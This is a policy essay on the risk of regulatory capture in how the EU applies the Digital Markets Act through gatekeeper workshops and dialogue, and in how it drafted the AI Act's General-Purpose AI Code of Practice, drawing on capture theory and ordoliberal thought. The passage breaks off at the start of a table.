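# Regulatory capture risk in the EU's Digital Markets Act workshops and AI Code of Practice

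## How firms take part in applying the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the AI Act are European Union laws. The DMA, from 2022, imposes fixed duties on the largest online platforms to keep digital markets open and fair. Part of the AI Act, from 2024, covers general-purpose AI models, which can serve many tasks and be built into many products. Both laws set broad duties and leave much of the detail for later. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, works out that detail in talks with the companies that must comply and other interested parties. This has practical benefits because the companies know their own products best, but it also carries a risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests.

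Two of these processes are open enough for outsiders to study. One is the public workshops where platforms present their DMA compliance. The other is the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which AI companies may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act.

### Gatekeepers and their duties

The DMA binds only companies the Commission has designated as gatekeepers. Under Article 3 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), a gatekeeper has a significant impact on the EU market, runs a service that businesses depend on to reach their customers, and holds an entrenched position or soon will. The Commission presumes that a company meets these criteria if it has had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years or has a market value of at least €75 billion, and if one of its services has consistently had 45 million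 monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. A company over those thresholds can still argue that its service is not an important gateway. Apple did so for Apple Ads and Apple Maps, and the Commission agreed in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). By April 2026 there were seven gatekeepers: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists 23 of their services, including Google Search, the App Store, WhatsApp and TikTok.

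A gatekeeper has six months from designation to meet the duties in Articles 5, 6 and 7. Article 5 consists largely of prohibitions. For example, a gatekeeper may not combine a user's personal data across its services without consent or stop app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. Article 6 requires more engineering. A gatekeeper must let rival app stores run on its operating system and give other companies' devices and apps "effective interoperability" with the same phone features that its own products use. Article 7 requires interoperability in messaging. WhatsApp must work with smaller services that request it, first for messages between two people, then for group messages, and within four years of designation for voice and video calls.

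The title of Article 6 describes its duties as "susceptible of being further specified", and Article 8 treats those in Article 7 the same way. A company can obey a ban on a contract clause by deleting the clause, but before it can obey a duty of effective interoperability, someone must decide which features the duty covers, what interface to use, how soon access must follow a request and which security checks apply. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which accompanied the review, gives two typical grounds for specifying a duty: technical complexity, and differences between gatekeepers' services that call for different ways of complying. Article 5 is not labelled this way, but it also contains open phrases. For example, the "specific choice" that users must have about their data was central to a dispute in which the Commission fined Meta €200 million in April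 2025, a decision Meta has appealed.

Specification is a formal procedure with deadlines. The Commission must send the gatekeeper its preliminary findings within three months of opening proceedings and adopt a binding decision within six. In between, it publishes a summary so that third parties can comment. These are business users, rivals, consumers and civil society groups, who are affected by a gatekeeper's compliance but not regulated by the DMA. The Commission finished two such cases in March 2025, both about Apple, and opened two about Alphabet in January 2026. A gatekeeper may also request a specification, but none had by April 2026, despite criticism that the law gives too little guidance. *The Anatomy of the DMA Process* (Feasey, Monti and de Streel, 2025) attributes the lack of requests to fear that the Commission would interpret the duty as broadly as possible.

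### Compliance reports and private dialogue

Most questions never reach a specification. Article 8 requires the gatekeeper to "ensure and demonstrate" compliance, so the company gives the first answer to every open question. It designs its own measures and describes them in a report to the Commission, due within six months of designation and updated at least once a year. It also publishes a non-confidential summary. Each gatekeeper must set up an internal compliance team that is independent of its operating business. *The institutional framework of the Digital Markets Act* (Tzanaki and Nowag, 2026) compares this team to a private monitor paid for by the company. Several respondents to the Commission's consultation on its review of the Act called the compliance reports self-serving narratives that nobody had independently verified.

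After the report, Commission officials and gatekeepers meet to discuss what the Commission describes as "every detail" of compliance proposals. The Commission calls these talks regulatory dialogue, and they are its primary method of enforcing the DMA. They have produced real changes. For example, Alphabet dropped its requirement that people use a Gmail address to open a Google account.

The term is loose. Tzanaki and Nowag apply it to the procedure in Article 8(3), where a gatekeeper files a reasoned submission about its plans, along with a version that the Commission can share with third parties. The Commission uses it for the whole series of meetings and exchanges, and for most of those the DMA imposes no comparable duty to show third parties what is being discussed. Third parties can also speak to the Commission themselves. The Commission's staff document describes an open-door policy,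 hundreds of meetings with businesses that might benefit from the DMA, and a whistleblower channel that had received 152 submissions since May 2024. But these conversations are separate, so a rival who takes part in one may not know what the gatekeeper proposed in another.

If dialogue fails, the Commission can open non-compliance proceedings, which may end in a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Tzanaki and Nowag describe the process as moving in stages from self-compliance to cooperation to enforcement, with the Commission deciding when to move to the next stage.

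### The workshops

The workshops are the public part of this process, and the DMA does not require them. The European Commission held the first four, on self-preferencing (a platform favouring its own products), messaging, app stores and data, between December 2022 and May 2023, before it had designated any gatekeepers. The first compliance workshops began eleven days after the duties took effect and ran from 18 to 26 March 2024, with separate days for Apple, Meta, Amazon, Alphabet, ByteDance and Microsoft. Booking was designated later, and the Commission scheduled its workshop for that November. The other six companies had second workshops in June and July 2025, and the Commission has committed to holding workshops every year.

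Each DMA workshop covers a single gatekeeper, whose staff present its compliance measures and take questions while the Commission moderates. The 2025 sessions dealt mainly with changes since the previous year. The Commission also asked the companies to explain how the AI features in their services comply with the DMA, according to Tech Policy Press' *Digital Markets Act Workshops* (2025). Presenters have some freedom in how they use their time. Alphabet opened its 2025 session by arguing that the DMA was deterring innovation and delaying new technology in the EU, Kirkwood (2025) reported in *Digital Markets Act Workshops*.

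Anyone can register to follow the Digital Markets Act workshops online, but seats in the Brussels room are limited. In its invitation to Apple's 2024 workshop, the European Commission gave priority to Apple's representatives, business users of its services, and associations that represent many stakeholders, such as consumer and human rights groups. Each organisation could send one person. Journalists, consultants, outside lawyers, academics and students had to watch online. The European Commission (2025) gave the same groups priority for Alphabet's workshop the following year. Both events were in English without interpretation, which is a bigger obstacle for a small consumer group than for a multinational.

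Timing changed more between the two rounds. Registration for a seat at Apple's 2024 workshop closed at noon on 7 March, the day Apple was due to publish its compliance report, so people had to register before they could properly read the report. In 2025 the companies filed their reports in March, and registration for a seat at Alphabet's workshop stayed open until 16 June.

Neither invitation contained the rules for questions, which the Commission promised to send later. Gatekeepers answer in their own words, and because the DMA does not provide for the workshops, it does not oblige them to answer questions from the floor, although the Commission can demand information under Article 21. Participants told the Commission that the events were generally useful but complained of evasive or incomplete replies, especially about the practical effect of gatekeepers' compliance measures. In 2025, after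 discussions with civil society, the Commission added transparency measures on participants' affiliations with gatekeepers. It also put recordings online.

Workshops don't produce decisions, but officials may hear complaints there that they then pursue in private, or test a company's explanation against the experience of people who use its services. Feasey and colleagues judged these exchanges among many parties much less intense than the Commission's bilateral ones, and found the open workshops "very scripted". Anyone looking for influence on how gatekeepers comply therefore also has to consider the many discussions held outside the workshops.

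### The AI Act and the drafting of the Code

The EU chose a written document over an ongoing dialogue for general-purpose AI. The AI Act was originally meant to regulate AI systems according to their intended use and risk. Lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). These rules apply to model providers, the companies that place such models on the EU market.

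Article 53 of the AI Act gives model providers four main duties. They must keep technical documentation that regulators can ask to see, give information to companies that build products on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

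The AI Act does not specify how much testing is enough, and a fixed figure would have become outdated. Article 56 instead requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, to encourage and facilitate codes of practice. The wording gives companies a slightly stronger role than other groups. The AI Office may invite model providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, whereas civil society, academia and other stakeholders "may support the process".

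Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office, not the companies, wrote the Code. They were the chairs and vice-chairs (together, "the chairs") of four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, assessing systemic risks, technical ways to reduce those risks, and risk management inside companies. About 1,000 participants joined the opening plenary on 30 September 2024. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) dates the start to July 2024, when the Commission opened a consultation on the Code, and puts participation in the first round at nearly 1,400.

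The chairs produced drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and gathered comments on each in writing and in meetings, some of which were only for model providers. They missed the legal deadline of 2 May 2025. The Commission published the final Code on 10 July, three weeks before the duties began to apply. It contains 40 measures in three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters concern all model providers, while the safety and security chapter concerns only those whose models pose a systemic risk.

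### What a signature is worth

Signing the Code is voluntary, and the AI Act imposes the same duties on signatories and non-signatories. Under Article 53(4), a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance, and so has to justify its own approach. The AI Office and the AI Board, on which the member states are represented, published an assessment on 1 August 2025 that found the Code adequate for demonstrating compliance.

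Signing the Code also has softer benefits. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said it would focus its supervision of signatories on whether they follow the Code, while other companies might receive more requests for information. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, it also considers commitments made in a code when setting fines.

The Commission can still investigate a company that has signed the Code, find that it has broken the AI Act and fine it. The Code is not legally binding in itself, so a signatory that departs from a measure has not broken the law for that reason alone, but it then needs another way to show compliance. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Marcelin and Apraxine note that Meta refused to sign. The Commission could give the Code general validity across the EU by approving it through an implementing act, unless a qualified majority of member states'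 experts rejected the move.

Following a harmonised standard helps a firm more than signing the Code does. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a private European standards body writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, any firm that follows it enjoys a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must treat the firm as complying with the parts of the law the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A signatory of the Code can use it to support its case, but still has to show that it complies.

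JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards for the AI Act. Its make-up has drawn complaints. Its first task is to write standards for high-risk AI systems, which include those used in education and the courts. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU has postponed the duties for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Marcelin and Apraxine expected standards to supplement the Code only "in a few years". Until then, no provider of a general-purpose model can claim the presumption of conformity.

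On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on model providers, a year after those duties took effect. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

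### One duty, two readings

A lot of money can depend on the details of a rule, as with the copyright duty. EU law lets companies mine online texts and images for data unless the rights-holder has reserved their rights, and Article 53 requires a provider's copyright policy to identify and respect such reservations. The article does not specify what form they must take.

On a narrow reading, a provider complies if its web crawler obeys robots.txt, a file that lists the pages on a website that crawlers should not visit. This takes little effort, because crawlers have been able to read such files since the 1990s. But the website's owner controls the file, and it works by web address, so a photographer whose picture appears on someone else's site cannot use it to object. According to Marcelin and Apraxine, rights-holders complain that the technology was never meant for this purpose and gives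 them too few options.

On a broad reading of the law, the provider must honour a reservation in any reasonable machine-readable form. One researcher whom Marcelin and Apraxine cite counted six other standards, some of which put the signal in a page's code or in the message a server sends with the page. A provider would have to look for all of them, decide what to do when they conflict, and discard more training data. Rights-holders have weakened their own case by not agreeing on a single replacement for robots.txt. Marcelin and Apraxine thought the law was uncertain enough that the Code could have accommodated either approach.

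In the final text of the AI Code of Practice, signatories promise to follow robots.txt and "other appropriate machine-readable protocols". A protocol can qualify if a standards organisation has adopted it, or if it is technically workable, widely used by rights-holders and generally agreed. Under the Code, that agreement is to come from further EU-level discussions between rights-holders, AI providers and other stakeholders.

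## What regulatory capture means and what would prove it

The Code's final wording on robots.txt falls between the narrow and broad readings of the copyright duty. That could be a fair compromise or the result of pressure from AI companies. Deciding which requires more than the wording alone. It also requires a definition of capture that excludes some cases.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) says that capture occurs when an industry, through its own "intent and action", consistently or repeatedly moves regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The definition covers the application of a law as well as its text, so it fits both the Commission's dialogue with gatekeepers and the drafting of the Code. A single bad decision does not qualify, and neither does a mistake by officials that happens to save a company money.

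People often use "capture" to describe lobbying, unequal access and conflicts of interest, which are related to capture but distinct from it. Lobbying is an attempt to persuade officials. It may fail, and the lobbyist may be right. Unequal access means that some parties get more meetings, seats or documents than others. This gives them more chances to persuade, but officials can still decide against them. A conflict of interest arises when an official or adviser has a personal stake that could pull against their duty to the public, such as shares in a company or the hope of a job there. This gives them a motive, but Carpenter and Moss consider motive far too little to prove capture, because any decision would look suspicious if judged by motive alone.

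Legitimate expert input is the hardest kind of influence to distinguish from capture. Suppose an AI company tells the AI Office that a proposed safety test gives false results for some models, and the AI Office replaces the test. The company has influenced a rule and may have saved money, but the public has a better test. In the same meeting, the company might exaggerate the cost of another measure and get it dropped. The two changes look alike from outside, and it takes technical knowledge to see that the second one hurt the public.

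### Concentrated benefits and diffuse costs

The oldest explanation of capture comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) summarises Olson as arguing that the general public's interest in a rule is too thinly spread to compete with a regulated industry's narrow one.

Suppose a softer version of a rule saves five firms €20 million each and costs 100 million users €2 each. The firms gain €100 million and the users lose €200 million, so society is €100 million worse off. Suppose also that a serious campaign, with lawyers and engineers, costs €1 million. One firm would pay for it alone if it raised the chance of getting the softer rule by more than five percentage points, because 5% of €20 million is €1 million. A user would spend more than €2 worth of time just reading the proposal.

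Two cents from every user would raise €2 million, enough for two such campaigns. But somebody would have to collect the money, and users who refused to pay would get the same protection as those who paid, which economists call free riding. The firms face this problem too, since each would like the other four to pay, but five companies can agree far more easily than 100 million people can.

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly to benefit it. He reasoned that when a policy costs each outsider very little, it isn't worth their effort even to find out about it. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although it has become the standard reference for the idea. An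 otherwise admiring essay in the online magazine ProMarket lists Stigler's sweeping claim about regulation first among the article's weaknesses.

Stigler's own evidence was mixed. He studied the weight limits that American states imposed on trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to them. The limits on four-wheel trucks were tighter where railway journeys were short, because trucks competed with trains most there. They were looser where farms had many trucks and where roads were good. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation between states. In a blatant case, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Still, good roads are also a public-interest reason to allow heavier trucks, and a correlation cannot prove that the railways obtained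 the limits. Stigler also tested whether larger and more urban occupations won protective licensing laws earlier, but conceded that those results were not robust.

The theory predicts who will spend money to influence a rule, not who will succeed. An industry's opponents are sometimes a well-defined group with a lot at stake. Veterinarians were the only occupation in Stigler's sample with a well-defined set of customers. Those customers were livestock farmers, and states with a lot of livestock for their rural population licensed veterinarians later. Gatekeepers have similar opponents. An app developer or a rival search service may have millions of euros at stake in one DMA duty, as publishers may in the AI Act's copyright duty. If the softer rule in the example also cost two rival companies €30 million each, they would have good reason to campaign against it. Users would benefit from that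 campaign, but only while they and the rivals wanted the same thing.

An industry may want stricter rules. Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to use regulation to keep newcomers out, and a demanding rule can do that if large companies can afford to comply and small ones cannot. Carpenter and Moss call the weakening of rules "corrosive capture" and think it fits most of the recent complaints better than Stigler's version does. Gatekeepers would plainly gain from weaker DMA duties. Capture could make the Code either weaker or more demanding, because a large model provider could benefit from lighter duties or from paperwork that a smaller rival cannot manage.

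Capture also comes in degrees. If the original rule in the example brought society €500 million in net benefits, the softer one still brings €400 million. Carpenter and Moss would call this weak capture, because the public is still better off with the rule than without it. In strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with an entirely new law and agency. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is common, and they criticise writers who argue for deregulation as soon as they suspect capture. Dickinson gives more weight to the danger. He treats capture by large technology companies as one reason to rely on general law, such as liability for harm, rather than new laws for each technology.

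### Dependence on the firms' information

Since companies know their own products best, officials may have to rely on them for information about what is feasible. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, explains how a company can gain control over the outcome by giving officials excessive amounts of this information. Her main case is the US Environmental Protection Agency, which must by law consider all the comments it receives on a proposed rule.

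The problem starts because the law sets no limit on what participants may submit. Companies with technical staff and lawyers send comments, letters and follow-up memoranda, and the agency has to do the work of reading them. Each addition also makes it more expensive for everyone else to keep up. Public interest groups have few specialists and struggle to persuade donors to fund work on obscure details, so some drop out, occasionally halfway through. Tripartism, which gives these groups the same access to information and discussions as the regulator and the firm, is meant to keep them involved. When they leave, the agency has a one-sided file and faces a credible threat of lawsuits, mostly from industry. Its staff may resist on many points and still give way on some, especially when time is short.

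Wagner argues that regulatory capture can happen even when officials are determined to resist it and the dominant companies are not trying to manipulate anyone.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of information capture in American AI policy by extracting the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses contained less evidence, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. The paper found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

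This counts against the simple claim that companies bury officials in studies, but it is not a full test of Wagner's argument. The researchers compared comments of equal length, which leaves out the effect of volume, a large part of her concern. They also excluded reports attached to the comments. Wagner's argument also covers information that companies provide in phone calls and meetings, which a study of written comments cannot measure.

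Interviews can reveal some of those less visible channels. Wei and colleagues (2024) used them in an early study of how industry might capture AI policy. Tran and colleagues cite that study among research describing the field as vulnerable. Such a study helps researchers decide where to look, but it cannot establish that companies changed a particular rule.

### Officials who share the industry's outlook

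Officials may also come to see the world as the industry does. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, calls this cultural capture. He argues that regulators are more likely to adopt a position if it comes from people they regard as members of their own group, people of higher status, or people they know socially. This can happen without the regulator expecting a reward or even noticing the influence.

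Kwak draws partly on experiments. In one, officers on a Swiss military training course trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, even though the army had assigned officers to platoons at random. In another, researchers labelled some participants "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but in effect at random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game.

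Kwak thinks all these influences favoured the banks before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Bankers had wealth and prestige, and famous economists supported their theories. People often moved between regulators and banks during their careers. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of US financial regulators registered as lobbyists. Banks could also meet regulators repeatedly. In early 2011 the head of the US derivatives regulator said that probably more than 90% of its 475 meetings in the previous five months had been with large institutions or corporations. Kwak contrasts this with environmental regulation, where agencies attract staff who want to protect the environment and large campaign groups can sometimes match industry's presence.

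Kwak expects the effect to be strongest when an issue is complex and the agency has little capacity to examine it. General-purpose AI meets the first condition. But the experiments show only that such influences exist, and Kwak admits that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that the influences decided the outcome. Bank regulators may simply have found the arguments for deregulation convincing, as many economists did. The view that deregulation served the public interest was plausible at the time.

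### The standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss ask three things of anyone who alleges capture:

- an account of the public interest that others can contest and that could turn out to be wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- action by the industry, with intent, that was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

The standard of proof is high because scholars have often inferred capture without establishing what the regulator did. One often-cited piece of evidence is an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission. Olney predicted that the commission would come to take the railways' view and could be made useful to them. But as Carpenter and Moss point out, the letter records what one interested observer expected, not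 what the commission did.

Stigler proposed inferring a law's true purpose from its effects, by looking at who gained and who lost. The economist Roger Noll objected that all regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners will nearly always find some. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the airline business, admitted no new major carrier between its creation in 1938 and the time Stigler wrote. Carpenter and Moss think this case probably comes closest to meeting their standard, but even here they find proof that the airlines' own actions caused the policy elusive.

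The requirement to show intent is the most disputable part of Carpenter and Moss's test. It excludes much of what Kwak describes, as well as Wagner's information capture when it happens by accident, even though a rule skewed by accident harms users just as much as one skewed on purpose. Ordoliberals, who want firm general rules to keep private economic power in check, would worry about the imbalance whether or not anyone proved intent. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test may miss some real cases, but they think false alarms are currently more common.

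They also write that the industry must "knowingly" push regulation away from the public interest. Read literally, this would rule out capture by any company that sincerely believes lighter rules are good for everybody, as many do. A more workable approach is to ask whether the company deliberately sought the change for its own benefit, and to judge separately whether the public lost by it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

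Suppose the softer rule in the invented example had appeared in the second draft of a real code, and someone blamed the five firms.

An attendance list might show that the firms sent 40 people to the meetings and consumer groups sent two. That would establish that access was unequal and that the firms had an opportunity to act, but not what anybody said or whether the drafters listened. The American regulator's count of 475 meetings has the same limitation.

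Interviews give more direct evidence of action and intent, because participants can describe what the firms asked for, which arguments they used and how officials reacted. But people who lost an argument have a reason to blame pressure, and officials have a reason to deny it. If Kwak is right, an honest official could also be unaware of having deferred to someone's status.

Comparing the drafts is the best way to establish what changed, when and in which direction, but it is weaker evidence of the cause. The case that the firms caused the change is stronger if they requested the softer wording before it appeared and the new text closely follows theirs. It is weaker if consumer groups or governments asked for the same change, or if the drafters rejected most of the firms' other requests. A study that counts only the successful requests will exaggerate the firms' influence.

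An official's reply to a comment is weak evidence too. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 US federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups.

Official inquiries have the best chance of connecting a request to a result, because investigators may be able to obtain emails and internal drafts that outsiders never see. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter welcomed a US senator's proposal that inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, should investigate capture, but he worried that they were already too busy. He also thought courts were poorly suited to the task. An inquiry whose mandate covers only procedure may find that officials kept bad records or ignored a conflict of interest without examining whether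 the rule became worse for the public.

### The statute as a yardstick

This evidence is of little use without an account of the public interest, and critics can fairly object that the term is too vague to test. Carpenter and Moss agree that the public interest is hard to measure, and they do not choose between judging it by the repeated choices of democratic majorities and judging it by economic calculations of costs and benefits. They require only that anyone alleging capture commit to an account that others can dispute. The invented example judged the public interest by total gains and losses in money. Someone who thought the rule protected privacy, and that privacy was worth more than €2 per person, could reject that account and explain why.

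Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that the statute's aims should be the standard for judging capture. Elected lawmakers have already agreed on those aims, so the accuser does not get to choose the standard. Openness and fairness are broad aims, but many of the DMA's duties are fairly concrete. For example, if a gatekeeper's own headphones could use a phone feature that a rival's headphones could not, one could compare this with the duty of effective interoperability without needing a broader theory of what is good for society.

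The yardstick is less useful when the statute leaves a detail open. A code that let model providers ignore every copyright reservation would contradict Article 53 of the AI Act, but one that recognised only robots.txt might not, because the article doesn't specify what form a reservation must take. The Code and much of the DMA dialogue exist to settle such details. A law may also have several aims. The AI Act is supposed to protect people from harm and to support innovation, so defenders of a lighter measure can usually appeal to one of its purposes.

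An industry may also have shaped the statute itself, in which case officials could apply it faithfully and still serve the industry. Legislatures, not agencies, created most of the truck limits and occupational licences that Stigler studied. Officials can also depart from a statute's aims for reasons unrelated to industry, such as a tight deadline or pressure from a government. Carpenter notes in ProMarket that too little systematic research still separates such departures from those caused by industry pressure.

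## The ordoliberal argument about private power and regulators

Before economists had a theory of regulatory capture, a group of German scholars worried that industry would use the state for its own purposes. Their school, ordoliberalism, began at the University of Freiburg in the 1930s with the economist Walter Eucken and the lawyers Franz Böhm and Hans Großmann-Doerth, and helped shape West Germany's post-war economy. Several legal historians also see its influence in EU competition law.

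### Eucken and Böhm on power

Eucken and Böhm lived through the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933. Firms in many industries belonged to cartels, which fixed prices or divided up markets, and German courts had enforced cartel agreements as ordinary contracts since 1897. From 1923 the government could act against cartels that abused their position, but it had to decide case by case and achieved little. Böhm saw this as an official in the economics ministry's cartel section.

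In a 1932 article on the state and the crisis of capitalism, Eucken argued that the German state had grown larger but weaker. Each new subsidy, tariff or rescue gave an industry a reason to organise, and governments came to depend on the groups they were supposed to govern.

Eucken's remedy was an "economic constitution", a basic political decision about how the economy should be ordered, which judges and officials then apply to particular cases. In *Principles of Economic Policy*, published in 1952 after his death, he asked the state to break up powerful economic groups or limit what they can do, and to set the rules of the economy instead of steering what happens under them. Ordoliberals call rule-setting, such as a ban on price-fixing, *Ordnungspolitik*, and steering, such as a minister's decision to rescue one steelworks, *Prozesspolitik*. This did not imply a weak state, as Eucken thought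 a monopoly office "just as indispensable as the Supreme Court".

Böhm contributed the idea that competition limits power as well as providing cheap goods. In a 1961 essay on democracy and economic power, he called it the greatest and most ingenious "instrument of disempowerment" in history. If a town has ten bakers, none of them can dictate terms, because customers and employees can go elsewhere. A town's only baker can dictate terms and use the extra profits to keep competitors out.

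Großmann-Doerth worried about private rule-making. In 1933 he wrote about the "self-created law of the economy", such as the standard terms that trade associations drew up and imposed on everyone who dealt with their members.

Applied to the DMA and the Code, the ordoliberal argument runs as follows:

1. Concentrated economic power turns into political power.
2. Officials who decide case by case are easier to influence than officials who apply general rules.
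3. Negotiated compliance and jointly written codes give officials more to decide case by case.
4. Such arrangements therefore invite capture by the most powerful firms.

### Does economic power become political power?

Küsters (2025), in *The Algorithmic Hand*, argues that large language models bring the two kinds of power closer together. He heads the digital department at the Berlin office of the Centrum für Europäische Politik, a think tank in the ordoliberal tradition. A search engine shows a list of links, but a chatbot usually gives one answer, so its owner controls which sources it uses, how it ranks them and how it words the result. Küsters cites an experiment in which people debated trivia, forecasts and moral dilemmas with either an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or a human who earned a bonus for persuading them. The model was more persuasive, whether it argued for a right or wrong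 answer. A company with such a product could influence both shoppers and voters, although the experiment doesn't show that any has tried.

The existence of the DMA counts against the ordoliberal claim that concentrated economic power becomes political power. Wörsdörfer (2022), in *The Digital Markets Act and E.U. Competition Policy*, notes that large technology companies spent substantial sums lobbying to avoid designation as gatekeepers or to weaken the duties. Parliament and the member states adopted the law anyway. Industries can also have political power without being concentrated. European farms are mostly small, yet farmers have won generous subsidies for decades. Political power may depend instead on how well a group is organised.

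An ordoliberal can reply that concentration makes organising easy, since one very large company needs no association and has no free riders. Journalists follow the adoption of a major law, and politicians can win votes by standing up to an unpopular company, but few people follow a dispute about the technical conditions for connecting a smartwatch to a phone. The ordoliberal claim is therefore reasonable as a tendency, and more so when a law is applied than when it is adopted, but wealth alone does not show that a company got its way.

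### Are general rules harder to influence?

Wörsdörfer (2023) makes the fullest case against discretion, in *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act*. He argues that ad hoc decisions give lobbyists more occasions to intervene, often happen behind closed doors, can grant a privilege to one firm or industry, and make policy less predictable. In 1972 Hans Otto Lenel, an ordoliberal who had been Eucken's assistant, opposed giving the German economics minister discretion to permit mergers that restrict competition if they might benefit the wider economy. Lenel thought such benefits too vague to work as a rule. He also pointed out that a company could go to court if the minister refused permission, but nobody could if the minister granted it.

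However, lobbyists can also influence general rules while they are being written. West Germany's competition act of 1957 banned cartels in principle, but only after industry had fought the bill for years and won a list of exceptions. Several DMA duties protect advertisers, and Budzinski and Mendelsohn (2022), in *Regulating Big Tech*, suspect that lobbying by the advertising industry may explain why. Their evidence is only circumstantial: advertising organisations are among the largest lobbying groups in Brussels, and the economic case for giving advertisers so much attention is uncertain.

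Another difficulty is that competition law, which ordoliberals support, also works case by case. An authority has to decide whether a particular company abused its position in a particular market, but it must publish its decision with reasons, and the company can challenge the evidence in court. Lenel objected to the minister's power partly because it lacked this kind of check. The claim is more convincing if it covers only decisions that officials make in private and never have to defend.

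The DMA is also a general rule only in a loose sense. Its criteria for gatekeepers are general, but so far only seven companies meet them, so anyone who proposes a change to a duty can work out which company would gain.

### Do negotiation and codes widen discretion?

Budzinski and Mendelsohn point out that lawmakers removed the word "dialogue" from the DMA but kept the practice. Under Article 8, a gatekeeper can ask the Commission to assess whether its measures are good enough. The Commission can decline, so it has discretion over the talks as well as their result.

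One could object that the discretion comes from the wording of the law rather than the talks. Someone would have to decide what "effective interoperability" means even if Commission officials never met anyone from Apple. The Code may even reduce discretion, because the AI Office would otherwise have to judge each provider's safety methods separately. Everyone can read the same 40 measures, so an official who quietly excused one signatory from a measure would struggle to explain it to the others.

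This is a good reply for the Code, but the chairs had to choose among many possible measures, so the important question becomes who influenced them during drafting. Großmann-Doerth's complaint about self-made law applies only partly to the Code, because the companies did not write it themselves. It applies more directly to harmonised standards, which private bodies write.

The reply works less well for the private part of the DMA dialogue, where the parties can bargain over things the law's wording does not settle, such as how long a company may take to make a change or whether a partial improvement is enough to avoid a formal case. Outsiders may never learn that these points were negotiable.

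### Who gains from a negotiated solution?

Budzinski and Mendelsohn think capture could occur through what they call a "collusive equilibrium" between a regulator and a gatekeeper. The regulator wants to settle disputes and show that it has worked hard, while the company wants a duty that burdens it little. A complicated solution that few outsiders understand, and that changes little in practice, can satisfy both without anyone taking a bribe or even acting in bad faith. Rivals and users, who are not part of the talks, are left worse off.

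Making the talks more formal would not necessarily help. In competition cases, companies can already offer commitments, which become binding if the Commission accepts them. Budzinski and Mendelsohn note that critics see the same kind of cosy deal in this procedure, and that it has made technology cases longer.

This is a theory about incentives, written before the DMA's duties applied, so it offers no example of such a deal under the DMA. Officials may also have the opposite incentive, because a commissioner can gain more public credit from a large fine than from a quiet settlement. Rivals with a lot of money at stake have good reason to attack a weak solution, and journalists will listen to them.

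But rivals can only challenge what they can see, and they see much less of ordinary meetings than of a formal specification. The argument for expecting capture is therefore strongest for private talks on technical subjects, and weaker where well-informed opponents can read the proposals and respond.

### From competition policy to sector regulation

Budzinski and Mendelsohn's more basic objection is that the DMA, although it grew out of competition cases, has moved a long way towards sector regulation. Competition law covers all firms and usually deals with abuses after they happen, while sector regulation sets duties in advance for certain firms in one industry, as with telephone and energy networks. The DMA's messaging duties, for example, are almost identical to provisions in telecoms law.

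Budzinski and Mendelsohn expect capture to be more likely under such a system. One reason is that a regulator and a regulated company deal with each other every year, whereas a competition case eventually ends. They also expect the administration to keep growing, and they count 39 obligations in the final DMA, more than twice as many as in the first draft.

In their view, rules set in advance make sense under four conditions. They applied these to large online services:

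| Condition | Their judgement |
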